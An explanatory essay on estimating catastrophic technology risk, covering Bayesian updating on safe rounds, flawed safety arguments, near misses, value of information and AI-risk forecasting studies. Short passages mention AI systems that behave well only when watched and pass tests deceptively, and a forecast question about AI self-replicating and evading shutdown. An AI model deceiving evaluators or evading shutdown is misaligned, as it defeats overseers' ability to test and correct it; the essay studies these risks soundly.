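An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with named actors, places and a sequence of steps. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the result and writes the next story.

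One year, a US government programme for terrorism insurance asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack has happened in any city. Using this exercise as a model, Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars.

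In one model, the expected loss from a type of event is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. An analyst who relies on history thinks of an imaginable risk with probability π, so on average misses a share 1 − π of the expected loss. For example, underwriters might judge that an event would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would understate the expected annual loss by $400 million on average.

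The routine can also lower an estimate. People who have spent weeks writing a vivid disaster scenario may come to think it likely, but underwriters who took no part in the writing can still judge its frequency to be close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues therefore keep the two groups separate. They also want each story to include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, so that the exercise produces safeguards as well as estimates.

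Carpenter and colleagues' proof that speculation improves on history assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would question that assumption, because there are no real events to check it against. The Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal, because insurers were asked what the bomb would cost but not how likely it was. An insurer knows what it covers near that street corner, but has no comparable basis for estimating the frequency of radioactive car bombs. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories, that published scenarios could help attackers, and that an AI system with harmful aims might choose actions that it knows nobody has imagined.

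### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Whatever method produces an estimate, someone may have made a mistake in applying it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability an actor needs is

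P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate. This accounts for almost all of the total, which is about a thousand times the reported risk.

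One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also cite an overall rate of 1–2% for dosing errors in hospitals, where the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. They split P(A), the probability that a particular report's argument is sound, into the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate and that the calculations are correct. With illustrative values of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, P(A) is 98.8%.

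An error could make a risk estimate too high or too low. Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives one in a billion, the error is more likely to have made it too low, because practically any other value is higher. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a counterexample. If someone calculates the chance that Bob wins a lottery and has misunderstood how the lottery works, the mistake is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. An estimate therefore isn't suspect just because it is tiny, and the correction depends on P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. But for a new physical experiment or technology, a flaw in the safety argument removes the main reason for thinking the catastrophe nearly impossible.

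Physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature all the time. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in the collider's safety assessment at roughly one in ten or one in a hundred, and treats this as most of the upper bound on the total risk. The actual risk is lower than this bound because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of an error has to be multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A second, independent argument lowers the bound considerably. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

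For larger risks the correction is usually small, as in Ord and colleagues' example of a 10% estimate that becomes 10.001%. The correction is larger if the analysis is shaky and an error would be serious. In the deployment example, the actor could have a report that puts the risk at 1% and think there is a 10% chance that the report is wrong, in which case the risk is 20%. The mean risk is again 2.9%. The actor has to estimate the 10% itself because no analysis can calculate its own probability of being wrong.

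### Revising the belief after safe rounds

Under Bayes' rule, an actor shifts its belief towards whichever hypothesis gave the higher probability to what happened. For two hypotheses, the rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | high-risk) / P(evidence | low-risk)

In the deployment example, which uses illustrative figures, the prior odds that the technology is high-risk are 1 to 9. A round passes without a catastrophe with probability 0.80 if the technology is high-risk and 0.99 if it is low-risk, so each safe round multiplies the odds by 0.808. After one safe round, the belief that the technology is high-risk falls from 10% to 8.2%. After ten, it falls to 1.3%, and the mean risk falls from 2.9% to about 1.2%. However many safe rounds follow, the mean stays above 1%, which is the risk if the technology is low-risk.

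The prior still matters after ten rounds. An actor that began with a 50% belief in the high-risk kind would start with a mean risk of 10.5% and need seven safe rounds to get below the cutoff. After ten, its belief would be 10.6%, slightly above the 10% the first actor started with. Ten safe rounds are strong evidence here only because an actor facing a 20% risk in each round would be unlikely to survive them all. If the two kinds carried risks of 1% and 2%, ten safe rounds would lower a 10% belief only to 9.1%, and lowering it to 1.3% would take about 210 rounds.

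The true risk need not be one of two values. To allow every value from 0 to 1, statisticians often use a beta distribution as the prior. Its two parameters, a and b, act like counts of catastrophes and safe rounds that the actor has already seen, and its mean is a/(a + b). After s catastrophes in n rounds, the mean becomes

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

This is the beta-binomial update. If s is zero, only the denominator grows. A beta prior with the same mean and variance as the deployment example has a = 0.22 and b = 7.44, so it carries about as much weight as eight rounds of experience. After ten safe rounds its mean is 1.3%, almost the same as under the two-kind prior. After a hundred its mean is 0.2%, compared with 1% under the two-kind prior, because the beta prior allows for technologies much safer than the low-risk kind.

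Laplace's rule of succession sets both a and b to 1, which makes every level of risk equally likely at the start. After n safe rounds the mean risk is 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% after ten. The rule starts from a mean risk of 50%, though it can look neutral. An actor that followed it would need 20 safe rounds before deployment looked worthwhile.

### How many safe trials a low bound needs

An actor can avoid choosing a prior by asking which levels of risk would make the safe record unlikely. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of n safe trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the risk after n trials without a failure, which they call the rule of three. A risk above this bound would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, but concluding that the risk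 is below the bound with 95% probability would require a prior.

Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe per trial is below 1% takes 299 safe trials. A bound of one in a million takes about three million, and the one-in-a-billion figure in Ord and colleagues' example would take about three billion, or eight million years at one trial a day.

Each direct trial of a catastrophic risk could cause the catastrophe. In the deployment example, the actor needs 62 safe rounds to show at this standard that the risk is below the cutoff, but has only a 48% chance of getting through them. Even the low-risk kind of technology would fail in almost half of all attempts to complete the 62 rounds. Direct trials can therefore support a very low bound only if a failed trial is survivable, so in practice the evidence comes from smaller versions, earlier models, tests and near misses.

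### Safe records from weaker systems

A weaker system's safety record may not apply to a stronger one. Suppose the actor has completed ten safe rounds and now plans to deploy a more capable version. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the new version is of the same kind as the old one, and a 30% chance that the change makes the old record irrelevant, in which case its belief that the new version is high-risk would return to 10%. Its overall belief that the new version is high-risk is then 0.7 × 1.3% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.9%, three times the figure for the old version. A thousand more safe rounds with the old version could not lower it below 3%. As with Ord and colleagues' flawed reports, doubt about whether the evidence applies limits how far the evidence can lower the belief.

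Greater capability may also bring new dangers. If the actor thinks that a version to which the record doesn't apply would have a 50% chance of being high-risk, its belief in high risk rises to 15.9% and its mean risk to 4.0%. The actor would then have reason to be more worried after ten safe rounds than it was at the start.

Some AI systems might behave well only while people are watching. Carpenter and colleagues note that open-ended testing cannot fully reveal the risks of systems with concealed capabilities or deceptive strategies. Such a system can pass a test almost as often as a safe one, which brings the ratio of the two probabilities in Bayes' rule close to 1. If a dangerous system passes each test 99% of the time and a safe one always passes, ten passes lower a 10% belief that the system is dangerous only to 9.1%. More tests of the same sort would therefore help the actor little,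 and it needs a test that a dangerous system would probably fail.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but didn't. On several shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster, hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rocket joints, but every shuttle came home. Some managers took the safe returns as a sign that the seals had a margin of safety, while engineers such as Roger Boisjoly took the erosion as a warning and opposed launching *Challenger*.

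Both readings can be rational, because a near miss is evidence about two things. A dangerous situation arose, which suggests that such situations are common, and a safeguard held, which suggests that safeguards work. In a separate example, an actor puts the chance of a dangerous situation in each round at 10% and the chance that the safeguard then fails at 50%, for a total risk of 5%. The actor knows very little about the safeguard, so its belief about the failure rate is uniform, like Laplace's. One near miss lowers the estimated chance of failure from 50% to 33%.

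If the 10% rests on the equivalent of only ten rounds of experience, the same near miss raises it to 18% and the total risk to 6.1%. If it rests on a hundred rounds, the near miss raises it only to 11%, and the total risk falls to 3.6%. The near miss therefore increases the estimated risk for an actor that had little idea how often danger arises, but reduces it for one that knew this well and had never seen its safeguard tested.

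People don't reliably distinguish between harm avoided by luck and harm prevented by a safeguard. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The description changed their choices even when luck alone had prevented the harm, so the outcome was no evidence of how strong a safeguard was.

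### Histories that leave no survivors

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes humanity's past look safer than it was. Suppose that a severe event had probability P of happening in some past period, and that our ancestors would have survived it with probability Q. Among the possible histories that still contain observers, the event happened in a share equal to

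P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the possible histories in which humanity survives, only about 9% include the catastrophe. Someone who estimated the danger from the historical record would therefore tend to put it far too low. As the chance of survival approaches zero, so does the share of surviving histories that include the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is common. Ćirković and colleagues apply this argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions.

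The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that this is the same sort of bias as survivorship bias. Survival is evidence of low risk even for an actor that could not have observed the alternative. Of 1,000 actors with the odds in the deployment example, about 825 survive ten rounds, and about 11 of those hold the high-risk technology. A survivor that ignored its clean record because it could not have observed any other would still believe it had a 10% chance of holding the high-risk technology, but only 1.3% of survivors do.

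Humanity has only one history and no other survivors to count. A defender of the anthropic shadow can say that we should take our own existence as given before looking at the record. A clean record, one without the catastrophe, is then certain whether the risk was high or low, so it is not evidence about the risk. The objection is that we learned that we exist, and a dangerous past would have made our existence less likely. The ordinary Bayesian calculation counts our existence as evidence, and so gives a clean record the same weight whether or not the catastrophe would have killed the observer.

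Survivorship bias in the strict sense does arise when one actor studies others. A regulator that inspected only the 825 surviving actors would find that 1.3% of them held the high-risk kind. If it applied that figure to new entrants, it would underestimate their chance of holding the high-risk kind by a factor of almost eight.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

All of these updates require a complete prior, which few actors could defend. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem. A nuclear reactor's protection system may pass thousands of tests, but nobody can say what they should have believed before testing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, proposed a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits only to a partial belief, such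 as 90% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 1%. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the worst result after updating on the evidence.

In the deployment example, the partial belief fits the original prior but leaves open how bad the other 10% of cases might be. Before any evidence, catastrophe is certain in those cases under the worst prior, and the mean risk is 10.9%. Ten safe rounds rule out certain catastrophe. Under the new worst prior, the bad cases have a risk of about 10%, which is high enough to affect the mean noticeably but low enough to leave a fair chance of ten safe rounds. The mean risk is now 1.4%.

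| Prior | Mean risk before any round | After 1 safe round | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds, 1% or 20% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Beta with the same mean and variance | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 33% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Conservative: 90% sure the risk is at most 1% | 10.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

After ten rounds, the conservative estimate is only slightly higher than the estimate from the full two-kind prior, so the actor loses little by claiming less. The method assumes that every round carries the same risk, and someone still has to justify the 90%, perhaps from the quality of the design and its checks. The method also gives an actor with a strict cutoff, such as 4.8%, no way to begin. The actor would refuse the first round, when its estimate is 10.9%, and so never obtain the one safe round that would have lowered the estimate to 3.6%.

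## What is information about the risk worth, and when does it justify waiting?

An actor that cannot justify a first round of deployment could still test the technology or wait for other people's research. Tests cost money and waiting takes time, so the actor has to weigh both against how much the evidence would improve its choice.

### The value of perfect information

The value of information is how much an actor's expected result improves if it can see the information before choosing. To calculate it, find the best option under each possible finding, average the results by the probability of each finding, and subtract what the actor could expect without the information:

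value of information = Σ P(finding) × (best expected utility given the finding) − (best expected utility now)

In the deployment example, whose figures are illustrative, an actor with no further information deploys and has an expected payoff of 0.391. Suppose an infallible test could show whether the technology is low-risk or high-risk. With probability 0.9 it is low-risk, and the actor deploys and expects 0.79. With probability 0.1 it is high-risk, and the actor refuses and gets 0. Before the test, the actor expects 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.711, so the test is worth 0.711 − 0.391 = 0.32. The entire gain comes from avoiding a 10% chance of deploying a technology with an expected payoff of −3.2.

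Even this test would not show whether a catastrophe will happen. An actor that knew this in advance would expect 0.971, a gain of 0.58. The 0.26 of that gain that the test cannot provide reflects aleatory uncertainty.

### Imperfect tests

Real tests make errors. Suppose a test flags 70% of high-risk technologies and 10% of low-risk ones. It flags 16% of all technologies, and 44% of those are high-risk. The mean risk is 9.3% after a flag and 1.7% without one, so the actor should deploy only if the test raises no flag. The actor's expected payoff is then 0.81 × 0.79 − 0.03 × 3.2 = 0.544, which makes the test worth about 0.15. With the test, the actor avoids 0.224 of expected losses from high-risk technologies but loses 0.071 of expected gains from low-risk ones that the test wrongly flags.

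A test that flagged 20% of high-risk technologies and 10% of low-risk ones would be worth nothing. A flag would double the odds that a technology is high-risk, but the mean risk would rise only to 4.5%, still below the cutoff, so the actor would deploy whatever the test showed. In this example, a flag can change the decision only if it is more than 2.2 times as likely for a high-risk technology as for a low-risk one.

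Perfect information can be worthless for the same reason. If the two kinds carried risks of 2% and 4%, the actor would deploy either, so it would gain nothing by learning which it had.

The actor's starting belief matters as much as the quality of the test. The table compares the test above with a stricter one that flags 95% of high-risk technologies but also 40% of low-risk ones.

| Belief that the technology is high-risk | Choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the 70%/10% test | Value of the 95%/40% test |
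|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Deploy | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 20% | Refuse | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 50% | Refuse | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |

Information is worth most to an actor that is nearly indifferent between deploying and refusing, which here means one that believes there is about a 20% chance the technology is high-risk. An actor that puts the chance at 50% would still refuse a technology that passed the first test, because that test misses too many high-risk technologies. This actor needs the stricter test, even though it rejects 40% of low-risk technologies. Two actors can therefore disagree about which test to choose even if they agree on each test's accuracy.

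### Why free information cannot hurt a lone actor

None of the values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved that an actor that maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, because it can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway.

The same conclusion follows from Jensen's inequality. If π is the actor's belief that the technology is high-risk, the best result it can expect is the larger of 0 and 0.79 − 3.99π. The graph of this slopes down to zero at about 20% and then stays flat, so it is convex. A test moves the actor's belief from 10% to either 44% or 3.6%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 10%, because an actor cannot expect evidence to move its belief in a known direction. Because the graph is convex, the actor's average result at those two beliefs, weighted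 the same way, cannot be lower than its result at 10%.

The mathematician David Blackwell used this idea to compare sources of information. One test is more informative than another, in his sense, if every expected utility maximiser would do at least as well with it, whatever their payoffs and starting beliefs. Adding random reporting errors to a test makes it less informative. Neither test in the table is more informative than the other, because an actor who starts at 10% prefers the first and an actor who starts at 50% prefers the second.

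Good's result holds on average, so a particular test can still lead an actor to reject a beneficial technology. It also assumes that the actor revises its beliefs correctly and that nobody else changes their behaviour because of the information. Information can lose its value or do harm when actors are rivals.

### Waiting for an answer

Even free information may take time to arrive. Suppose perfect information about the kind of technology will arrive next period, and a unit of payoff next period is worth δ today. Waiting is then worth 0.711 × δ, while deploying now is worth 0.391. The actor should wait if δ is above 0.55.

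If the actor could never learn anything, it would deploy at once, because delay would only reduce the value of deploying, which is 0.391 now. With δ at 0.9, for example, waiting is worth 0.352 without learning and 0.640 with it. Delay alone loses 0.039, but the information adds 0.288 in present value, so the actor gains 0.249 by keeping the choice open, which is the option value of waiting.

If a payoff loses 5% of its value with each year of delay, the actor should be willing to wait up to a little over eleven years for perfect information, and a little over six for the result of the 70%/10% test. But research may not produce an answer by any fixed date. If there is instead a constant chance each year that someone discovers which kind the technology is, the actor should wait only if that chance is above about 6%.

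Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, identified this effect in 1974. The standard example is wild land, which a society can preserve now and develop later but cannot restore once it has built there. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, summarise the 1974 result as showing that even a risk-neutral society, one that cares only about average outcomes, should favour choices that leave it more flexibility. A planner who replaces the uncertain future with its average, and ignores the fact that more will be known later, makes irreversible choices too readily. Economists call the extra value of the flexible choice its quasi-option value, which is the 0.288 in the example with δ at 0.9.

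The decision to deploy has the same asymmetry, because an actor can refuse today and deploy next year, but cannot choose again after a catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the actor learns nothing from deploying and cannot stop partway. Models of learning from deployment relax these assumptions.

### When learning favours acting early

Expecting to learn more can be a reason to be more careful in the meantime, but it is not always one. Economists call this reason for caution the irreversibility effect.

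Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found the general condition under which expecting better information later justifies less risky activity today. Let c be the amount of risky activity the actor undertakes today, and let J(c, p) be the best result it can expect later if its belief is then p. The slope of J with respect to c measures how a little more activity today changes the actor's prospects. Expecting better information always leads to less activity today if that slope is a concave (downward-bending) function of the belief, and to more activity if it is convex. This is because better information spreads out the beliefs the actor may end up with, which lowers the average of a concave function and raises the average of a convex one.

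The deployment example is a yes-or-no version of this. An actor that deploys now has no later decisions, so its expected result is linear in its belief about the risk, while an actor that waits can still choose, so its expected result is convex. The advantage of deploying now is the first function minus the second, which is concave, so better information can only strengthen the case for waiting.

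The conclusion can reverse if the irreversible step is the precaution, because the prospect of learning can then be a reason to postpone it. Suppose deployment is due next period, and the actor can build a safeguard that makes the high-risk kind of technology as safe as the low-risk kind. The safeguard costs 0.2 if built now and 0.5 if built just before deployment, and the actor cannot recover the money either way. If the actor will never learn which kind it has, it should build now, which gives 0.79 − 0.2 = 0.59, compared with 0.391 for deploying without the safeguard. If it will learn the kind before deployment, it should wait and build only if the technology turns out to be high-risk, which costs 0.05 on average and gives 0.79 − 0.05 = 0.74.

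Charles Kolstad raised this objection for climate policy in 1996. According to Gollier and colleagues, he observed that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. In his model, this second kind of irreversibility makes early precaution a mistake. A year later, Alistair and David Ulph showed that the irreversibility effect can fail even in a textbook model of global warming, where higher emissions today are sometimes optimal.

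One reason is that today's emissions limit later choices and also add to a stock of gas that does harm directly, whatever society decides next. The limit may also never matter. The irreversibility in climate models is that society cannot emit a negative amount, and Gollier and colleagues think it rather unlikely that anyone would want to.

### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues worked out when the prospect of better information favours caution in problems where harm accumulates. In their model, a society consumes a free good in two periods. The good may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on the total amount consumed, less whatever has decayed. Before the second period, researchers publish a finding about how toxic it is, and society adjusts its consumption. Gollier and colleagues asked whether society should consume less in the first period if it expects better research.

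The prospect of better research affects current consumption in two opposing ways. Research will let society match its later consumption to the true danger, so society can expect to be better off and has less reason to limit consumption now. But later consumption will also vary more, because it will depend on what researchers find. A society that saves more when its future is less certain will respond by consuming less now.

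The balance depends on two properties of the utility function v:

- **Absolute risk aversion**, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone dislikes a risk.
- **Absolute prudence**, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more someone saves when future income becomes riskier.

For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, better information reduces consumption today if and only if P is at least 2A. With the utility functions in Jones's model of AI, A is γ divided by consumption and P is (γ + 1) divided by consumption, so the condition holds only if the curvature γ is at most 1. With log utility, where γ is exactly 1, the quality of the research doesn't affect consumption today. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why studies using some well-known climate models with log utility found that learning had little or no effect on the best policy.

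Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so in practice the condition does not settle whether the prospect of better research justifies less caution today. Raising γ from 1 to 2 made Jones's society far less willing to accept a risk of extinction, but in the model of Gollier and colleagues it makes better research a reason to be less careful today. These results are compatible because Jones's model concerns how much risk is acceptable, while the model of Gollier and colleagues concerns whether to cut back before or after the research arrives.

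An irreversibility constraint, which prevents society from removing the toxic stock faster than it decays, strengthens the case for caution when P is at least 2A. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, Gollier and colleagues suppose that research improves from useless to moderately informative, so that a finding can move the probability of severe damage from 50% to 70% or 30%. First-period consumption then falls from 10 to 4 without the constraint and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the two effects conflict, and better research sometimes lowers consumption and sometimes raises it.

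Their model fits gradual harm better than catastrophe because damage grows in proportion to use, and society always reaches the second period and can cut back. An actor that might not reach the second period cannot count on making up for early mistakes, so the deployment example is a closer guide for it. The case for safeguards with large sunk costs still depends on how soon the actor will learn whether it needs them. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich add aversion to ambiguity as a third possible reason for caution.

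### Which questions would change forecasts of AI risk?

An actor that pays for research still has to choose what to investigate. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which discoveries would most change people's estimates of the risk from AI.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, which ran in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists, found partly through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, participants read, argued online and held moderated video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

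The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events whose occurrence or absence would change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened. The organisers calculated the corresponding probability if the event did not happen.

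They then scored each question by its "value of information", a term they used differently from decision theorists. Their score measures how much the answer is expected to change a forecaster's belief, whether or not it would change any decision. They express it as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from being told whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI shows this and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't, the question scores about 2%.

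| Event by 2030 | Median score, concerned group | Median score, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2.04% | Below 0.01% |
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
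| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

The highest-scoring question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted people would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. If so, the question helps predict beliefs but tells researchers little about what to study. Some popular topics, including whether the US government would require testing before deployment, scored zero for the median member of each group.

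The sceptics' scores partly reflect their low initial estimates of the risk. The median sceptic put it at 0.1% and so could not, without contradicting that estimate, expect more than a 10% chance of ever revising it above 1%. Some events would greatly raise the sceptics' estimates but scored low because the sceptics thought them so unlikely. For example, two AI disasters with large and growing death tolls would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but that sceptic gave them only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030.

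A question that changes beliefs may still be useless for a decision. Suppose the median member of each group had to make the choice in the deployment example, treating their forecast as the risk of deploying. None of the questions would raise the sceptic's estimate above the 4.8% cutoff. The concerned participant would refuse even if the named researchers halved their estimates, because that would lower the risk only to 6%. The question about a theoretical solution to making AI safe scored lower, at 1.51%, but a solution would reduce the estimate to 2% and change the decision. The concerned group gave this a 5% chance, so learning whether it had happened would be worth about 0.03 in payoff, while the highest-scoring question would be worth nothing.

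### How much of the disagreement do these questions explain?

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question would bring the two groups closer together. The question about METR's findings had the largest expected effect. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the answer would close about 5% of the gap in expectation.

If testers found these capabilities, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would barely move, so the gap would widen. If testers did not find them, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. How much the gap is expected to narrow depends on whose probability for the finding is used. The concerned participant gave it a 31.5% chance, which leaves the gap unchanged on average because that participant's current estimate of 22.9% already accounts for both possibilities.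 The sceptic gave it only a 15% chance, and so expected the concerned participant to become less worried. The published 5% comes from combining the two participants' probabilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement. Their evidence supports this for questions considered one at a time, but they did not ask how people would respond to several surprising events together, and the combined effect could be larger. They also acknowledge that they may have missed the best questions.

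The two groups agreed more about the distant future. When asked about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in human population or well-being, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which a few years of evidence can only partly settle.

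Argument alone did little to change either group's estimate of the risk. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points during the project, but half of those who lowered their estimates cited new interest in regulation rather than anything the sceptics had said. The sceptics' median barely moved. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that four months of discussion in the institute's earlier tournament did not materially move either side.

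### Finding better questions

The institute also tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those forecasters already discuss. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024). Each person estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters then scored.

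They compared 13 of these interview questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The difference for later questions was similar in size but not statistically significant. Eight quick forecasts per question are weak evidence, and the platforms were not trying to find questions of this kind. Still, the results suggest that a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether its answer is worth finding out.

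The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Forecasters would learn a great deal from both, but only after serious harm had occurred. McCaslin and colleagues score a question by how much its answer would change beliefs, regardless of when the answer would arrive. An actor deciding whether to deploy would often gain more from a less informative test that it could run beforehand.

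## Should an actor learn by waiting or by deploying?

An actor cannot always test for a risk before deployment. Drug trials reveal some side effects, but others appear only after millions of people have taken a medicine, or after a few have taken it for many years. Evidence about a technology's risk can also come from its use or from the passage of time. An actor that learns by waiting holds back wider deployment while researchers work and events unfold, and gives up the gains in the meantime. An actor that learns by deploying collects the gains and the evidence from real use, but exposes itself to the danger it is trying to measure. Economists who have modelled this choice give conflicting advice, mainly because they assume different sources of evidence.

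### When time alone brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. It is uncertain whether the new technology has seriously harmful uses. If it does, they come to light at a random date, an event Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Every sector that has switched would then be better off switching back, but some cannot, and those sectors suffer damage from then on. The rest of the economy carries on, so a disaster in this model is milder than a catastrophe.

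Let μ be society's belief that a disaster is coming, and let λ be the hazard rate if it is. While nothing happens, Bayes' rule makes the belief change at the rate

μ′ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In their numerical example, society starts with a belief of 20% and λ is 5% a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each quiet year then lowers the odds of a disaster by about 5%. Let η be the chance that a sector cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once

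yearly gain in output > μ × λ × η × (cost of being stuck)

Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch to the new technology first. The others should follow as years without a disaster lower μ and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. If all sectors switched at once and the disaster came, many would be unable to switch back, including some where the damage is worst.

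The table applies the formula to the two growth rates in the example. The old technology grows at 2% a year, society discounts the future at 4%, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that grows 3.8% a year |
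|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because each time the belief halves, the damage society can accept risking roughly doubles. Adoption of the faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at first, since it soon outproduces the old one, but then falls behind. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. For example, an AI system that writes better also writes more harmful disinformation. The present value of all the damage in a stuck sector is therefore 71 times the current yearly damage if the technology grows at 2.6%, but 500 times if it grows at 3.8%. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the gains from a fast-growing technology lie far in the future.

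The result that faster growth calls for slower adoption depends on a low discount rate and very large damage. The figure of 500 arises only because growth of 3.8% is so close to the discount rate of 4%. At a discount rate of 6%, the two multiples are 29 and 45. Under the same formula, the faster technology then reaches every sector in about 24 years and the slower one in about 31, so the ranking reverses. The ranking also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, because society would keep using the technology there even after a disaster.

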